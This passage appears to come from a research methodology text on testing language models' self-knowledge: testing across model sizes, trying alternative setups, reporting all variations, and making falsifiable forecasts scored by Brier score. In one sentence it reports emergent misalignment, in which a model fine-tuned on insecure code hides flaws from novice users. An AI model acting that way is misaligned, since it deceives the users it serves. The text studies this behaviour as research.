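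Tests on a smaller model can still be misleading about a larger one. Fine-tuning on insecure code caused much less emergent misalignment in weaker models, perhaps because they did not understand why hiding a flaw from a novice is malicious. In experiments by Atkinson and colleagues, small Qwen3 models learned their preferences well but never learned to report them accurately. Testing several sizes would show whether this ability grows with size, and fine-tuning a copy on neutral data would show how much the model's self-descriptions change after any fine-tuning.

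When a model fails in one setup, researchers should try another before calling the failure a limit. Paraphrasing raised GPT-3's score on the chatbot descriptions, and pairing a new fact with a familiar one reversed the main conclusion about two-hop questions. The same fine-tuning data also worked on checkpoints from some stages of pretraining but not others. Researchers who try many variations should decide beforehand how many they will run and report all of them, because continuing until something works will overstate the model's ability.

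A prediction should be specific enough to be wrong. For example, a researcher might give a 70% chance that a model trained to take risks will call itself risk-taking in at least half of 100 answers, while a control model does so in fewer than 10. The forecast's squared error, which the Brier score averages across forecasts, would be 0.09 if this happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Asking several people for probabilities on a list of outcomes, including some that nobody expects, would provide the numbers that the 2025 survey lacks. The forecasters should also see the exact questions and training data, since people who disagree about a model's "self-awareness" may be imagining different tests.
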